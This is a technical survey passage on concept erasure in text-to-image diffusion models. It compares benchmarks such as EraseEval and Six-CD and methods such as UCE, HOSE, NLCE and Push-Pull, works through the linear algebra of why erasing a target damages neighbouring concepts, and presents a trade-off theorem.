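The original model's score on these prompts is a poor baseline. Removing the target should make the other objects easier to draw, so the edit may have done harm even if the edited model matches that score. A better baseline would be the original model's score on the same prompts with the target's name taken out.

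The score also doesn't measure whether the target was erased. AC has the best score in the table, but in the character category its target still appears in a third of the images.

Moon and colleagues left harmful content out of this test because it tends to affect the whole prompt. One of their prompts for violence describes a city under aerial bombardment, with flames around crumbling skyscrapers and civilians running away. A language model would list the flames and ruined buildings as things to keep because they are physical objects, but they also make the scene violent. The test would therefore penalize a method that correctly removed them.

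### Pairs of prompts in Six-CD

*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, already had the pairs of prompts that a better baseline requires. Each prompt has two versions, one with the unwanted concept and one without it. For a celebrity, the first version might be the person's name followed by "is dancing in the rain", and the second "dancing in the rain".

The edited model generates an image from the version that names the target, $p^{+}$, and CLIP compares the image with the text of the version that doesn't, $p^{-}$:

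$$S_{\text{in-prompt}} = \cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(f_C(p^{+})),\ \mathrm{CLIP}(p^{-})\big)$$

Here $f_C$ is the model after concept $C$ is erased. Ren and colleagues call the ability they measure "in-prompt retainability". In one of their examples, the prompt describes Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. Safe Distillation Diffusion (SDD), a fine-tuning method, removed the fireworks along with Iron Man.

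This score takes less work than selective alignment because it needs no questions, but it gives only one number for the whole sentence, so you can't tell from it that the fireworks are missing. It also needs a separate test of erasure, because if the prompt is "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" and the model draws exactly that, the image will still match "eating a burger" quite well.

### EraseEval

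In February 2025, Fuchi and Takagi released EraseEval, which combines a test of this kind with two others. It doesn't test neighbours such as Minnie Mouse, although the paper's title suggests that it measures precision and one of its three protocols deals with "related" concepts.

In the first protocol, GPT-4o writes an imaginative prompt $p$ that names the target, and tries again, up to five times, if the original model $f$ fails to draw the target from it. The original and edited models then generate images from the prompt, and GPT-4o writes a detailed caption for each image. The two captions should be the same except where they mention the target. A text encoder, TE, turns them into vectors, and the score is their similarity:

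$$M_1 = \lambda \cos\big(\mathrm{TE}(\mathrm{cap}),\ \mathrm{TE}(\mathrm{cap}_C)\big)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if both the captioning model and a separate detector find the target in the edited model's image, and 1 otherwise.

The second protocol uses prompts that evoke the target without naming it. For Van Gogh's style, one prompt describes a lone oak reaching into a swirling, starry night. Fuchi and Takagi look for prompts that make the original model produce the target, then compare the two models' images directly with an image encoder, IE:

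$$M_2 = \lambda \cos\big(\mathrm{IE}(f(p)),\ \mathrm{IE}(f_C(p))\big)$$

The third protocol uses 1,000 everyday captions from COCO. $M_3$ compares how well the images match their captions, using the CLIP score CS. $M_4$ compares how far the images are from real photographs, using CMMD, a distance between sets of CLIP vectors that replaces FID:

$$M_3 = \min\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{CS}(f) - \mathrm{CS}(f_C)}{\mathrm{CS}(f)},\ 1\right)$$

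$$M_4 = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{CMMD}(f_C) - \mathrm{CMMD}(f)}{\mathrm{CMMD}(f)},\ 1\right)\right)$$

Both are 1 if the edited model does at least as well as the original. $M_4$ falls to 0 once the distance has doubled. The final score is the geometric mean of all four, so that one very low value pulls down the total:

$$M = \sqrt[4]{M_1 \cdot M_2 \cdot M_3 \cdot M_4}$$

Fuchi and Takagi tested eleven methods on eighteen targets: six objects, four styles, four pieces of copyrighted content and four celebrities. The methods included three that use fine-tuning (SDD, SalUn and EAP) and a closed-form method, LocoEdit, as well as methods that appeared in other benchmarks. The table gives the final score $M$.

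| Method | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted content | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0.877 | 0.790 | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| UCE | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.881 | 0.859 |
| EAP | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| MACE | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.897 | 0.868 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.729 | 0.654 | 0.896 | 0.904 |
| LocoEdit | 0.725 | 0.663 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| SalUn | 0.633 | 0.688 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| SPM | 0.653 | 0.632 | 0.791 | 0.871 |
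| ESD | 0.617 | 0.641 | 0.815 | 0.852 |
| AC | 0.611 | 0.668 | 0.801 | 0.844 |
| SDD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Proper names and unusual objects were easy to remove when the prompt named them, but common animals weren't. ESD scored 0 on $M_1$ for cats, dogs and frogs, and about 0.97 for golf balls, petrol pumps and tench (a fish). Styles were easy to bring back with indirect wording. For Van Gogh, seven of the eleven methods scored exactly 0 on $M_2$.

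### Why EraseEval isn't a test of neighbours

SDD's results show that $M_1$ depends little on the rest of the prompt. SDD ruined the model's general output, with an $M_4$ of 0 for every target and an $M_3$ below 0.4 in most cases. Yet its average $M_1$ for copyrighted content was 0.940, close to the other ten methods' range of 0.951 to 0.970. The text encoder seems to give almost any two detailed captions a high similarity, even when one describes a ruined image.

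So most of the variation in $M_1$ comes from $\lambda$. The low scores for animals are mostly close to multiples of 0.097, as they would be if $M_1$ were about 0.97 times the fraction of ten images that lack the target. In practice, $M_1$ measures whether the target is gone and hardly measures whether the sunglasses and the fish are still there.

SDD also has the highest $M_2$ for styles, at 0.578, well ahead of Receler's 0.415. After SDD, the model can barely draw anything, including images in Van Gogh's style, so $\lambda$ stays at 1, and its images still get a moderate similarity score against the original model's. A test of neighbouring styles would have put SDD at or near the bottom.

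The prompts are the more basic problem. Fuchi and Takagi tell GPT-4o to find wording that brings the target back, and give the example of describing Snoopy as the dog in *Peanuts*. If the edited model draws Snoopy, it fails. But the protocol includes no prompts for Charlie Brown or another cartoon dog, so a model could lose the ability to draw either without lowering its score. And since the original model's image contains Snoopy, even a perfect erasure makes the edited model's image less like it. The highest scores will tend to go to edits that replace Snoopy with something very similar.

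The geometric mean penalizes SDD, but it is less strict than it looks, because the published totals match the geometric means of each category's averages. Seven methods scored 0 on $M_2$ for Van Gogh, and their totals for him would also be 0 if Fuchi and Takagi had calculated $M$ for each target first. With category averages, MACE still gets 0.721 for styles.

EraseEval is a reasonable test of whether a target returns when users describe it indirectly, and it includes a broad check for general damage, but it can mislead as a measure of precision. For copyrighted content, AC scores third from last, below Receler, even though AC kept 96% of the neighbours of erased characters in Moon and colleagues' benchmark and Receler kept only 64%.

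### Colours, counts and positions

A prompt also includes details that a list of objects leaves out. Selective alignment gives full marks for a lake and a fish even if the prompt asked for three red fish to the left of the lake. The SEE benchmark found that erasure makes colours and materials leak between objects more often, and a later study tested this kind of damage with many more methods.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seventeen methods. They tested the edited models on T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, two standard sets of prompts that check whether a model can combine several requirements in one picture. They excluded any prompt that mentioned nudity, so the study measures damage to the general ability to follow a detailed prompt. Users also need that ability when a prompt names the erased concept.

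The next table shows the change in each skill on T2I-CompBench++. The medians are calculated from the published results.

| Skill | Original model's score | Mean change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving objects the right colour | 0.357 | −29% | −15% |
| Giving objects the right texture | 0.397 | −26% | −14% |
| Giving objects the right shape | 0.326 | −10% | +6% |
| Placing objects left, right, above or below | 0.117 | −41% | −31% |
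| Placing objects in front or behind | 0.299 | −20% | −7% |
| Drawing the right number of objects | 0.449 | −23% | −5% |

The means make the damage look more general than it is, because a few methods severely degraded the model. EraseDiff lowered the average score by 84% and Scissorhands by 63%. A typical method hardly affected counting but lowered the scores for colours, textures and especially positions. The original model is also weakest on positions, so the 31% fall there is from 0.117 to about 0.080.

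GenEval results, which cover twelve of the methods, are similar. UCE left the success rate for single objects unchanged at about 93%, but the rate for two objects fell from 35.1% to 26.8%. UCE's apparent 38.5% relative drop on positions is much weaker evidence, because the original model succeeds only 3.3% of the time on that task. The published figures fit a fall from 13 successes to 8 in 400 images, which could easily be chance.

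The study also partly fills the gap that Moon and colleagues left for harmful content. Komaei Koma and colleagues took 200 prompts that lead to nudity, had ChatGPT rewrite them without it ("a naked man" became "a man"), and scored how well each edited model's images matched the rewritten prompts. UCE scored 1.8% lower than the original model, Receler 4.0%, ESD 9.2% and MACE 36.6%. This test measures how well a model preserves content very close to the erased concept, but not what happens to the man or his surroundings when the prompt does ask for nudity.

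Erasing nudity doesn't have to severely damage these skills, at least with the prompts tested, although Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off. The four methods with the worst losses removed nudity from every test image, but so did two versions of ResAlign, which lost only 2.8% and 5.7% of the average score on T2I-CompBench++. A method called ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of images with no average loss on that benchmark, though it lost 14.7% on the rewritten prompts. MACE removed it from 89.5% and lost 16.6%.

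*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) tries to protect these links between words directly. It first removes the target from the encoded prompt, then makes small corrections to the encoding during the early denoising steps, when the layout of the image is still forming. The corrections pull each remaining adjective and its noun together and push the remaining words away from what is left of the target. A reference for each token specifies what that token should encode once the target is gone. In the prompt about Sonic, "serene" should stay attached to "lake" after his name has lost its effect.

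### Good on one test, bad on the other

Methods that spare the rest of the prompt also tend to spare neighbours. Across the seven methods in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, the rank correlation between selective alignment and pinpoint-ness is 0.75. The main exception is Receler, which ranks fourth at sparing neighbours and last at sparing the rest of the prompt.

The two measures differ far more in the size of the losses than in how they rank the methods. ESD keeps 97% of the original model's selective alignment but only 44% of its pinpoint-ness, and MACE keeps 100% and 52%. The gap is even clearer for Sonic. After SA erased him, the model drew 58% of the other objects in his prompts, compared with 54% for the original, but its pinpoint-ness fell from 0.555 to 0.213. Checking only for those other objects, such as the sunglasses and the fish, would have missed the loss of most of Sonic's neighbours.

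The tests can disagree because they measure different kinds of damage. When the prompt names Sonic, the edit should erase him, and the test measures how much else in the image it changes. When the prompt names a neighbouring concept instead, the edit should change nothing. A method may replace Sonic cleanly but also alter images whose prompts don't name him, or it may leave most of those images alone but damage the rest of the picture when it erases him.

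UCE and MACE both removed Buzz Lightyear, the astronaut toy from *Toy Story*, almost completely, leaving him in 1.5% and 1.2% of images respectively, but they differed in what else they damaged. UCE kept 86% of the original's score for his neighbours, but its score for the other objects in his prompts fell from 0.542 to 0.340. MACE raised the score for those objects from 0.542 to 0.657 but kept only 61% of the original's score for his neighbours. If a service rejects every prompt that names Buzz, MACE's advantage doesn't matter and UCE is the better choice. If the service accepts those prompts and must return a usable picture without him, MACE may be worth the damage to his neighbours.

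## Why neighbouring concepts are damaged and how methods try to spare them

Erasing a concept damages its neighbours because their text vectors are similar and pass through the same weights. The cross-attention matrices that turn "Mickey Mouse" into keys and values do the same for "Minnie Mouse". An edit that changes a matrix's output for Mickey's vector also changes its output for every other vector that points partly in the same direction.

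Most concepts overlap to some extent. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) measured cosine similarities after the vectors had passed through these matrices in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The average was 0.48 between fifty celebrities and a general term such as "person", and still 0.37 between celebrities and randomly chosen object names. An edit can therefore affect concepts that seem unrelated, though it should damage the closest ones most.

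### How far a neighbour moves

UCE's closed-form solution makes it possible to calculate this effect exactly for a single matrix. Let $c$ be the target's text vector, $W_0$ the original matrix and $v^*$ the output that should replace the target's. The editor may also list neighbours $n_j$ to protect. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\|Wc - v^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|Wn_j - W_0 n_j\|^2 + \lambda\|W - W_0\|^2$$

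The first term moves the target to its new output, and the second holds the listed neighbours in place. The third penalises every change to the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this general protection. As *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, the third term also guarantees that the inverse in the solution exists. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W = \Big(v^* c^\top + \sum_j W_0 n_j n_j^\top + \lambda W_0\Big)\Big(cc^\top + \sum_j n_j n_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

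If the list of neighbours is empty, this is the solution of an older method called TIME, as *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) shows. For a target vector of length 1, the output for any vector $x$ then simplifies to

$$Wx = W_0x - \frac{c \cdot x}{1+\lambda}\,(W_0c - v^*)$$

Setting $x = c$ in this formula gives the target's own movement. Any other vector moves in the same direction, $c \cdot x$ times as far. If $x$ also has length 1, $c \cdot x$ is the cosine similarity, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 moves 80% as far as the target.

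Raising $\lambda$ shortens both movements by the same factor, so this proportion stays the same, and general protection spares the neighbour only by leaving more of the target unerased. A better way to reduce the damage is to choose a replacement $v^*$ close to the target's original output, which makes the last bracket smaller. This fits the experiments in *SELECT*, where distant substitutes did the most harm. Zhao and colleagues also say that models keep less of their general ability when the target and its substitute start further apart.

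Fine-tuning has the same tendency. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output for the target, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta g c^\top$. This moves the output for $x$ by $-\eta(c \cdot x)g$, which is also proportional to the overlap $c \cdot x$. Later steps and other layers complicate the result, but each step on the target's vector initially moves the outputs for its neighbours too.

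The formula is consistent with the results from SEE and EMMA, where damage was usually worst near the target. But it doesn't predict exactly which pictures will fail, because the rest of the network isn't linear. A neighbour may stay recognisable after a large movement in one layer or disappear after a small one.

### A worked case in two dimensions

Suppose that text vectors have only two numbers. The target is $(1, 0)$ and the neighbour is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The original matrix is the identity, which returns every vector unchanged. The editor sends the target to zero, sets $\lambda$ to 0.1 and protects no neighbours. The solution is

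$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The target's output falls to $(0.09, 0)$, and the neighbour's to $(0.07, 0.6)$. The neighbour keeps the component that the target lacks (loosely, Minnie's bow) but loses nearly all of the component they share (her ears).

Now suppose that the editor protects the neighbour with a weight of 1:

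$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.74 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.46\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.74 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.46\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.19 & 0.84\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives the first component of each output, the one that represents the target. It includes a second, unlisted neighbour and an unrelated concept at right angles to the target.

| Edit | Target (1, 0) | Listed neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | Unlisted neighbour (0.8, −0.6) | Unrelated concept (0, 1) |
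|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Target erased, nothing protected | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Target erased, one neighbour protected | 0.19 | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.84 |

Protection restores most of the listed neighbour, but it doubles what remains of the target. It also leaves the unlisted neighbour more damaged than it was without protection, and gives the unrelated concept a large component it never had. To restore the listed neighbour, the matrix has to rebuild the lost component from the neighbour's second number, which is all that distinguishes it from the target. The matrix then does the same to every other vector with a second number.

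The two-dimensional example exaggerates this side effect. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so an unlisted neighbour may differ from the target along a dimension of its own. In a three-dimensional version of the example, an unlisted neighbour at $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ would end with a first component of 0.15, so protecting the listed neighbour would neither reverse nor preserve the unlisted one.

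### Protecting chosen concepts

The most direct remedy is to list the concepts that should survive. Even a list containing only the empty prompt can help. Zhao and colleagues tested existing methods on ten object classes, with and without a term that protects this prompt. The term raised accuracy on the classes that should survive from 72.6% to 76.8% for UCE and from 75.7% to 82.9% for AC, and both methods also removed more of the target. Guidance may explain the gain, since it uses the empty-prompt prediction at every denoising step, so an edit that shifts this prediction affects every picture.

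A list of close neighbours, like the one FADE uses in training, gives more specific protection. But FADE's tests scored the same neighbours it had protected. In the worked case, testing only the listed neighbour would show a recovery from 0.07 to 0.66 but not the harm to the unlisted one.

People also choose lists of concepts to protect by what seems related, which may not be what the edit damages. In 2024 Bui and colleagues proposed protecting the concepts most sensitive to the edit instead. The damage matrix in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* supports this, because it includes fragile concepts such as "oboe" that few editors would think to protect when erasing a cartoon character.

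Several newer methods reduce the damage in other ways. Five come from 2026 papers that don't list the benchmark's pinpoint-ness score among their measures. Each research team chose which neighbouring or more distant concepts to test, so the results can't be compared directly with the scores of the seven older methods.

### Keeping the edit out of protected directions

UCE's protection is a penalty, so the solution can sacrifice some of a neighbour to erase more of the target. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, use a stricter constraint. They collect the vectors of the concepts to keep in a matrix $C_P$ and compute the eigenvectors of $C_P C_P^\top$. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions that the retained concepts use heavily, and those with eigenvalues near zero are directions they hardly use. The method builds a projection from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall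 below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$P_{\text{null}} = U_{<\varepsilon}U_{<\varepsilon}^\top$$

HOSE applies this projection to every weight change, so the changes have little effect on the retained concepts. It also sets a different threshold for shallow, middle and deep layers. The shallow layers, which handle edges and textures, get the smallest editable space, and the deep layers, which handle more specific concepts, get the largest.

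In the two-dimensional example, protecting $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves only the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$ free. An edit in that direction can send the target to zero without changing the listed neighbour, but it moves the unlisted neighbour's shared component from 0.8 to −0.8 and the unrelated concept's from 0 to 1.33. Strict protection for the list can therefore do more harm to concepts outside it. The closer a protected neighbour is to the target, the larger the required change, because less of the target lies in the free direction.

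A long and varied list should reduce this problem, and HOSE takes its retained concepts from large collections. It uses COCO captions when erasing unsafe content and WikiArt, a collection of paintings, when erasing styles. After erasing Van Gogh's style, Wei, Li and colleagues used LPIPS, a score for the visual difference between two images, to measure how much other styles had changed. The score was 0.39 for HOSE, 0.41 for UCE and 0.25 for SPEED, an earlier projection method without the layer-specific thresholds. HOSE erased Van Gogh's style more fully than SPEED but changed the other styles more.

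The object test used five classes that have little in common, including a church, a parachute and a tench, so it provides little evidence about close neighbours. Erasing "tench" still lowered the detection rates for churches and cassette players by 11 percentage points each. The published percentages suggest that each class had 36 images. If so, each drop is only four images, and chance could account for part of it.

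The ablation, which removes parts of the method one at a time, gives clearer evidence about projection. The scores without projection or layer thresholds are identical to UCE's, and the scores with projection alone are identical to SPEED's. Adding projection raised the CLIP score on COCO captions from 23.98 to 25.98, close to the original model's 26.38. This is good evidence that projection protects everyday content, but it doesn't show that projection protects close neighbours of an erased concept, such as Minnie Mouse.

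### Confining the edit to part of the image

Receler tries to limit the damage by acting only where the target appears. Huang and colleagues average the attention maps for the target's words and set a mask $M$ to 1 wherever the average reaches a threshold, and to 0 elsewhere. If $o^l$ is the output of the add-on module at layer $l$, training penalises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|o^l \odot (1-M)\|^2$$

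The symbol $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication, so any output outside the mask adds to the loss. This penalty should protect the lake behind Sonic, but it doesn't train the module to stay inactive when the prompt names a different character. If the module has learned to suppress features that Mickey and Minnie share, it will probably suppress them in pictures of Minnie too.

The benchmark results fit this explanation, because Receler spared very few of Pikachu's closest neighbours. It also ranked last at preserving the other content in prompts that name the target, so even the part of the image outside the mask wasn't well protected.

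Attention maps also do not always show reliably where a concept is in an image. Saha and colleagues found that attention stays concentrated when an edit succeeds but spreads across irrelevant parts of the image when the edit fails. With UCE and SPM, for example, attention for "horse" and "couch" spread into the background more than with other methods. A mask taken from the attention maps of a partly edited model may therefore be least accurate when some of the target concept remains.

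Masks are even less useful for styles, because brushstrokes and colours fill the whole picture. At an early denoising step, *Concept Corrector* (2025) looks for the regions that contain the target. At a later step, it checks for details that may extend across the image, so its mask then covers the whole image. The paper also notes that methods such as Receler rely on the target's words, which may not be in the prompt. If a prompt describes Mickey without naming him, such a method has no word from which to draw the mask.

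### Gates that act only when the target is present

A gate can avoid damaging neighbouring concepts by leaving the model unchanged unless it detects the target. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses one called a residual attention gate. Chatthee and colleagues excluded such detachable modules from their comparison because anyone with access to the model can remove them.

The gate still has to distinguish the target from its neighbours, which is the original problem again. Suppose it opens when a prompt's overlap with the target exceeds a threshold. In the worked case, the target scores 1 and the neighbour 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them. But if an indirect description of the target scores 0.7, any threshold low enough to open the gate for that description also opens it for the neighbour.

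GLoCE, another gated method, shows how much the result can depend on the target. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested it on prompts for two celebrities together, one of whom it had to erase. The target appeared in at most 1.3% of images, and the classifier recognised the other person in about 95%. UCE kept the other person in fewer than 60%.

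GLoCE often failed to remove a target flower or dog breed. After erasure, a classifier still found the bluetick, a hunting dog, in 28% of images and the camellia in 92%. Either the gate didn't open or the edit behind it was too weak, and the published scores don't show which. GLoCE kept more of the other flowers and breeds than most methods, but partly because it often failed to erase the target.

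### Restoring what the neighbours share

Shi and colleagues' method, NLCE, combines a gate with explicit protection for neighbours. It builds the list of neighbours automatically, first searching a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia titles, for those with text vectors close to the target's. It then discards abstract and rarely viewed terms and ranks the rest by their visual similarity to the target, as measured by CLIP.

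The program then represents the target and its neighbours by two projections, $P_F$ and $P_N$, and multiplies the key and value matrices by

$$P_c = (I - \beta P_F) + \gamma P_N P_F$$

The first part removes the target's direction with strength $\beta$. The second restores any component of that direction shared with the neighbours, with strength $\gamma$. Both strengths are between 0 and 1.

With plain projections and both strengths set to 1, the neighbour in the worked case recovers a shared component of 0.51, compared with 0 without restoration. But the formula also partly restores the target, whose output becomes $(0.64, 0.48)$. This is the neighbour's vector at 80% strength, so a request for Mickey would tend to produce a weak Minnie. That may be an acceptable replacement, but the unlisted neighbour also moves towards Minnie.

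NLCE tries to remove what remains of the target in two further stages. It runs the network once to find words that still overlap strongly with the target and the parts of the image that attend to them. On a second run, it reduces that attention and, where the attention is strong enough, also sets the network's internal features to zero. A neighbouring concept's words may overlap strongly enough with the target to trigger this removal too.

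The next table averages the published results for two flowers and two dog breeds, which Shi and colleagues erased one at a time. The original model scored 100% in both columns.

| Method | Images that still show the target (lower is better) | Accuracy on other flowers or breeds (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0% | 67% |
| MACE | 2% | 50% |
| SLD | 6% | 69% |
| NLCE | 7% | 80% |
| UCE | 9% | 56% |
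| GLoCE | 59% | 76% |

NLCE preserves the most and still removes nearly all of the target. The small differences in the first column mean little, because there were apparently only 25 images per target, judging by the percentages. The gap in retention between NLCE and UCE is much larger, at least 19 percentage points for every target.

Shi and colleagues chose the flower and dog collections, and the score averages over all the remaining classes, not just the closest ones. The automatic search may have put some of the tested breeds on NLCE's protected list. The experiment therefore shows that the method preserves related classes well overall, but not how well it preserves a close neighbour that the search misses.

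Erasing ten classes at once produced an even larger difference. UCE kept 10% accuracy on the other dogs and 23% on the other flowers, and MACE kept 2% or less on both. NLCE kept 92% on both, more than after erasing a single class. This is probably because, with several targets, NLCE applies an edit only if it detects the corresponding target in the prompt, so a request for another breed often triggers no edit. But the erasure was less complete, with the targets still appearing in 27% of dog images and 24% of flower images.

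### Suppressing finer features

Another explanation for the damage is that single neurons often respond to several concepts. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, try to separate those concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If one feature represents nudity and another represents people in general, an edit might suppress the first without changing the second.

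To find the target's features, the researchers compare average activations on prompts with the target, $\mu_c$, and without it, $\mu_{\neg c}$. Feature $f$ gets the score

$$S(f) = \frac{\mu_c(f)}{\sum_{f'}\mu_c(f')} - \frac{\mu_{\neg c}(f)}{\sum_{f'}\mu_{\neg c}(f')}$$

They select the cross-attention block with the highest-scoring feature, along with every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as much. They multiply the top feature by a negative number, between −5 and −9 depending on the concept, and scale the others in proportion to their scores. The autoencoder turns the altered features back into outputs, and the researchers train the block to reproduce those outputs. They also train it to keep its original outputs for prompts without the target concept. The finished model doesn't need the autoencoder, so there is no extra module for a user to remove.

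The method removes targets well from SDXL-Turbo, a newer and faster version of Stable Diffusion. In one-step generation, its average removal rate over four targets was 80%, compared with 41% for UCE. But the evidence for its precision comes from FID and measurements of internal features, and the study doesn't separately test close neighbours. UCE also had a better average FID in the same setting, at 21 against 30.

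One of the internal measurements is also hard to interpret. It takes the 20 most active features before and after the edit and computes

$$\text{FO} = \frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

where $r_c$ is the share that stays the same for prompts with the target and $r_{\neg c}$ is the share for other prompts. Concept Acupuncturist scored 0.90 and UCE 0.57. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may favour methods based on autoencoders. A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because an untouched model and one whose top features have all changed would both score exactly 0.5.

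The failures show the features don't always match concepts exactly. When the target was nudity, the edited model sometimes left out the whole person. Xiahou and colleagues think this happens partly because the method doesn't specify what should replace the target, such as a clothed person. They report that people still appear normally for other prompts and that weaker suppression reduces the problem.

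Suppressing one feature was enough to remove nudity, but none of the top five features could remove churches by itself. The features for parachutes were also dispersed, and in one-step generation the method removed parachutes less than half the time. Van Gogh's style affects the whole picture, so suppressing it sometimes changed the main subject. A method that separates features can therefore still damage more than the style it targets.

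### Changing less of the target

CoreUnlearn is designed to remove only the essential part of the target concept, the part that makes it recognisable. Zhao and colleagues take the difference between the network's predictions with the target prompt and with an empty prompt, and train a separate module to split it into four components. They assume the essential component changes with the text but stays stable when the image noise changes. The edit alters that component and is meant to preserve the other three.

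In the test with ten object classes, the edited model kept 87.8% accuracy on the classes meant to be spared, compared with 90.5% for the original model and 76.8% for UCE. The target was still recognisable in 9.4% of images, compared with 1.9% for UCE. The smaller edit did less damage to the other classes, but they aren't close neighbours of the target.

Push–Pull also makes a smaller edit, and Chatthee and colleagues tested it on concepts that it hadn't protected during training. UCE specifies an exact new output for the target. Push–Pull only requires the output to move far enough from the original while staying reasonably close to a general concept that the user supplies, such as "person" for Barack Obama. If $g$ is the vector for the general concept and "sim" is cosine similarity, the two losses are

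$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \max\big(\mathrm{sim}(Wc, W_0c) - m_{\text{push}},\, 0\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\mathrm{sim}(Wc, W_0g)}{\mathrm{sim}(W_0c, W_0g)},\, 0\right)$$

The push loss falls to zero once the target's new output is different enough from the old one, so it stops pushing them further apart. The pull loss keeps some of what the target shares with people in general. With $m_{\text{pull}}$ set to 0.4, a celebrity who starts with a similarity of 0.48 to "person" should keep at least 0.19. Two further losses limit changes to the general concept and the empty-prompt prediction.

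Using a ratio matters because the starting similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.88 among the fifty celebrities, so a fixed minimum would be too strict for some targets and too lenient for others. In the tests, the ratio balanced erasure and preservation better than a fixed minimum did. Removing the two further losses made preservation worse.

To measure preservation, Chatthee and colleagues used fifty other celebrities and fifty other styles, sampled at random from existing lists. Neither Push–Pull nor the competing methods could use them during training. This makes the test of unlisted neighbours fairer than FADE's, although a random celebrity isn't necessarily a close neighbour. In the published charts, no competing method both erased more and preserved more than Push–Pull in either category. Lowering $m_{\text{push}}$ in Push–Pull erases more of the target but moves its output further from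 the original.

Which words are edited may also matter. The main experiments applied the push to the target's words and to the end-of-prompt marker, whose vector carries information about the whole sentence. In a small follow-up, applying the push only to the target's words changed the background and the person's pose less.

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and newer architectures may respond differently. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE can edit any model with linear cross-attention projections, but the edit may not work. Chatthee and colleagues tried erasing three targets from FLUX, a newer model built on a transformer instead of a U-Net. UCE left the target in 33% of images, compared with 1% for Push–Pull and none for ESD. On CMMD, where lower values mean the images meant to survive changed less, Push–Pull scored 240, UCE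 268 and ESD 1,512.

The study also tested Push–Pull on Z-Image, another recent transformer model, by editing the layer that feeds the text into the network. In the sample images, the target disappeared and other concepts looked intact, but the study reports no scores for this model. For cartoon characters, it has no test set of similar characters on any architecture. The closest evidence is a sample from FLUX in which Donald Duck survives the erasure of Mickey Mouse with Push–Pull but changes substantially with ESD.

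## Whether erasure can be both complete and precise

Some methods remove certain targets almost completely and spare most nearby concepts. For many other targets, every method tested so far either leaves traces of the target or damages concepts close to it. Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this trade-off when the target and other concepts overlap inside the model. Their experiments support a link between overlap and damage, but their proof relies on assumptions that some methods don't satisfy.

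### Measuring the overlap

Wang and colleagues look at one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising, where each prompt $p$ produces a vector $\Phi(p)$. The target's region $\mathcal{R}_u$ contains the vectors of all prompts whose images show the target. They widen every concept's region by a radius $\rho$ and define the overlap as

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u}\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

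$\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. It is 0 if no other concept occupies any of the region and 1 if other concepts cover all of it.

These volumes are too hard to compute, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept that differ only in the concept's name. They count the target's vectors that lie close to a vector from a neighbouring concept, meaning no further apart than two typical vectors of the target. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimate is 0.89 for "dog", 0.82 for "bear", 0.81 for "horse", 0.77 for "cat" and 0.27 for "castle".

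The order of the targets is fairly stable, but their estimated values vary. For example, the estimate for "castle" is 0.27 at denoising step 25 and 0.77 at step 10.

### The theorem

The theorem relates an erasure's robustness $\varepsilon$ to its damage $\gamma$. An erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The damage $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the average distance the edit moves the vectors of prompts for other concepts.

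Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is smoothness: if two vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the probabilities of drawing the concept differ by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. This has to hold within each model and between the original and the edited one. The second is that a robust edit moves every vector in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. They conclude that

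$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

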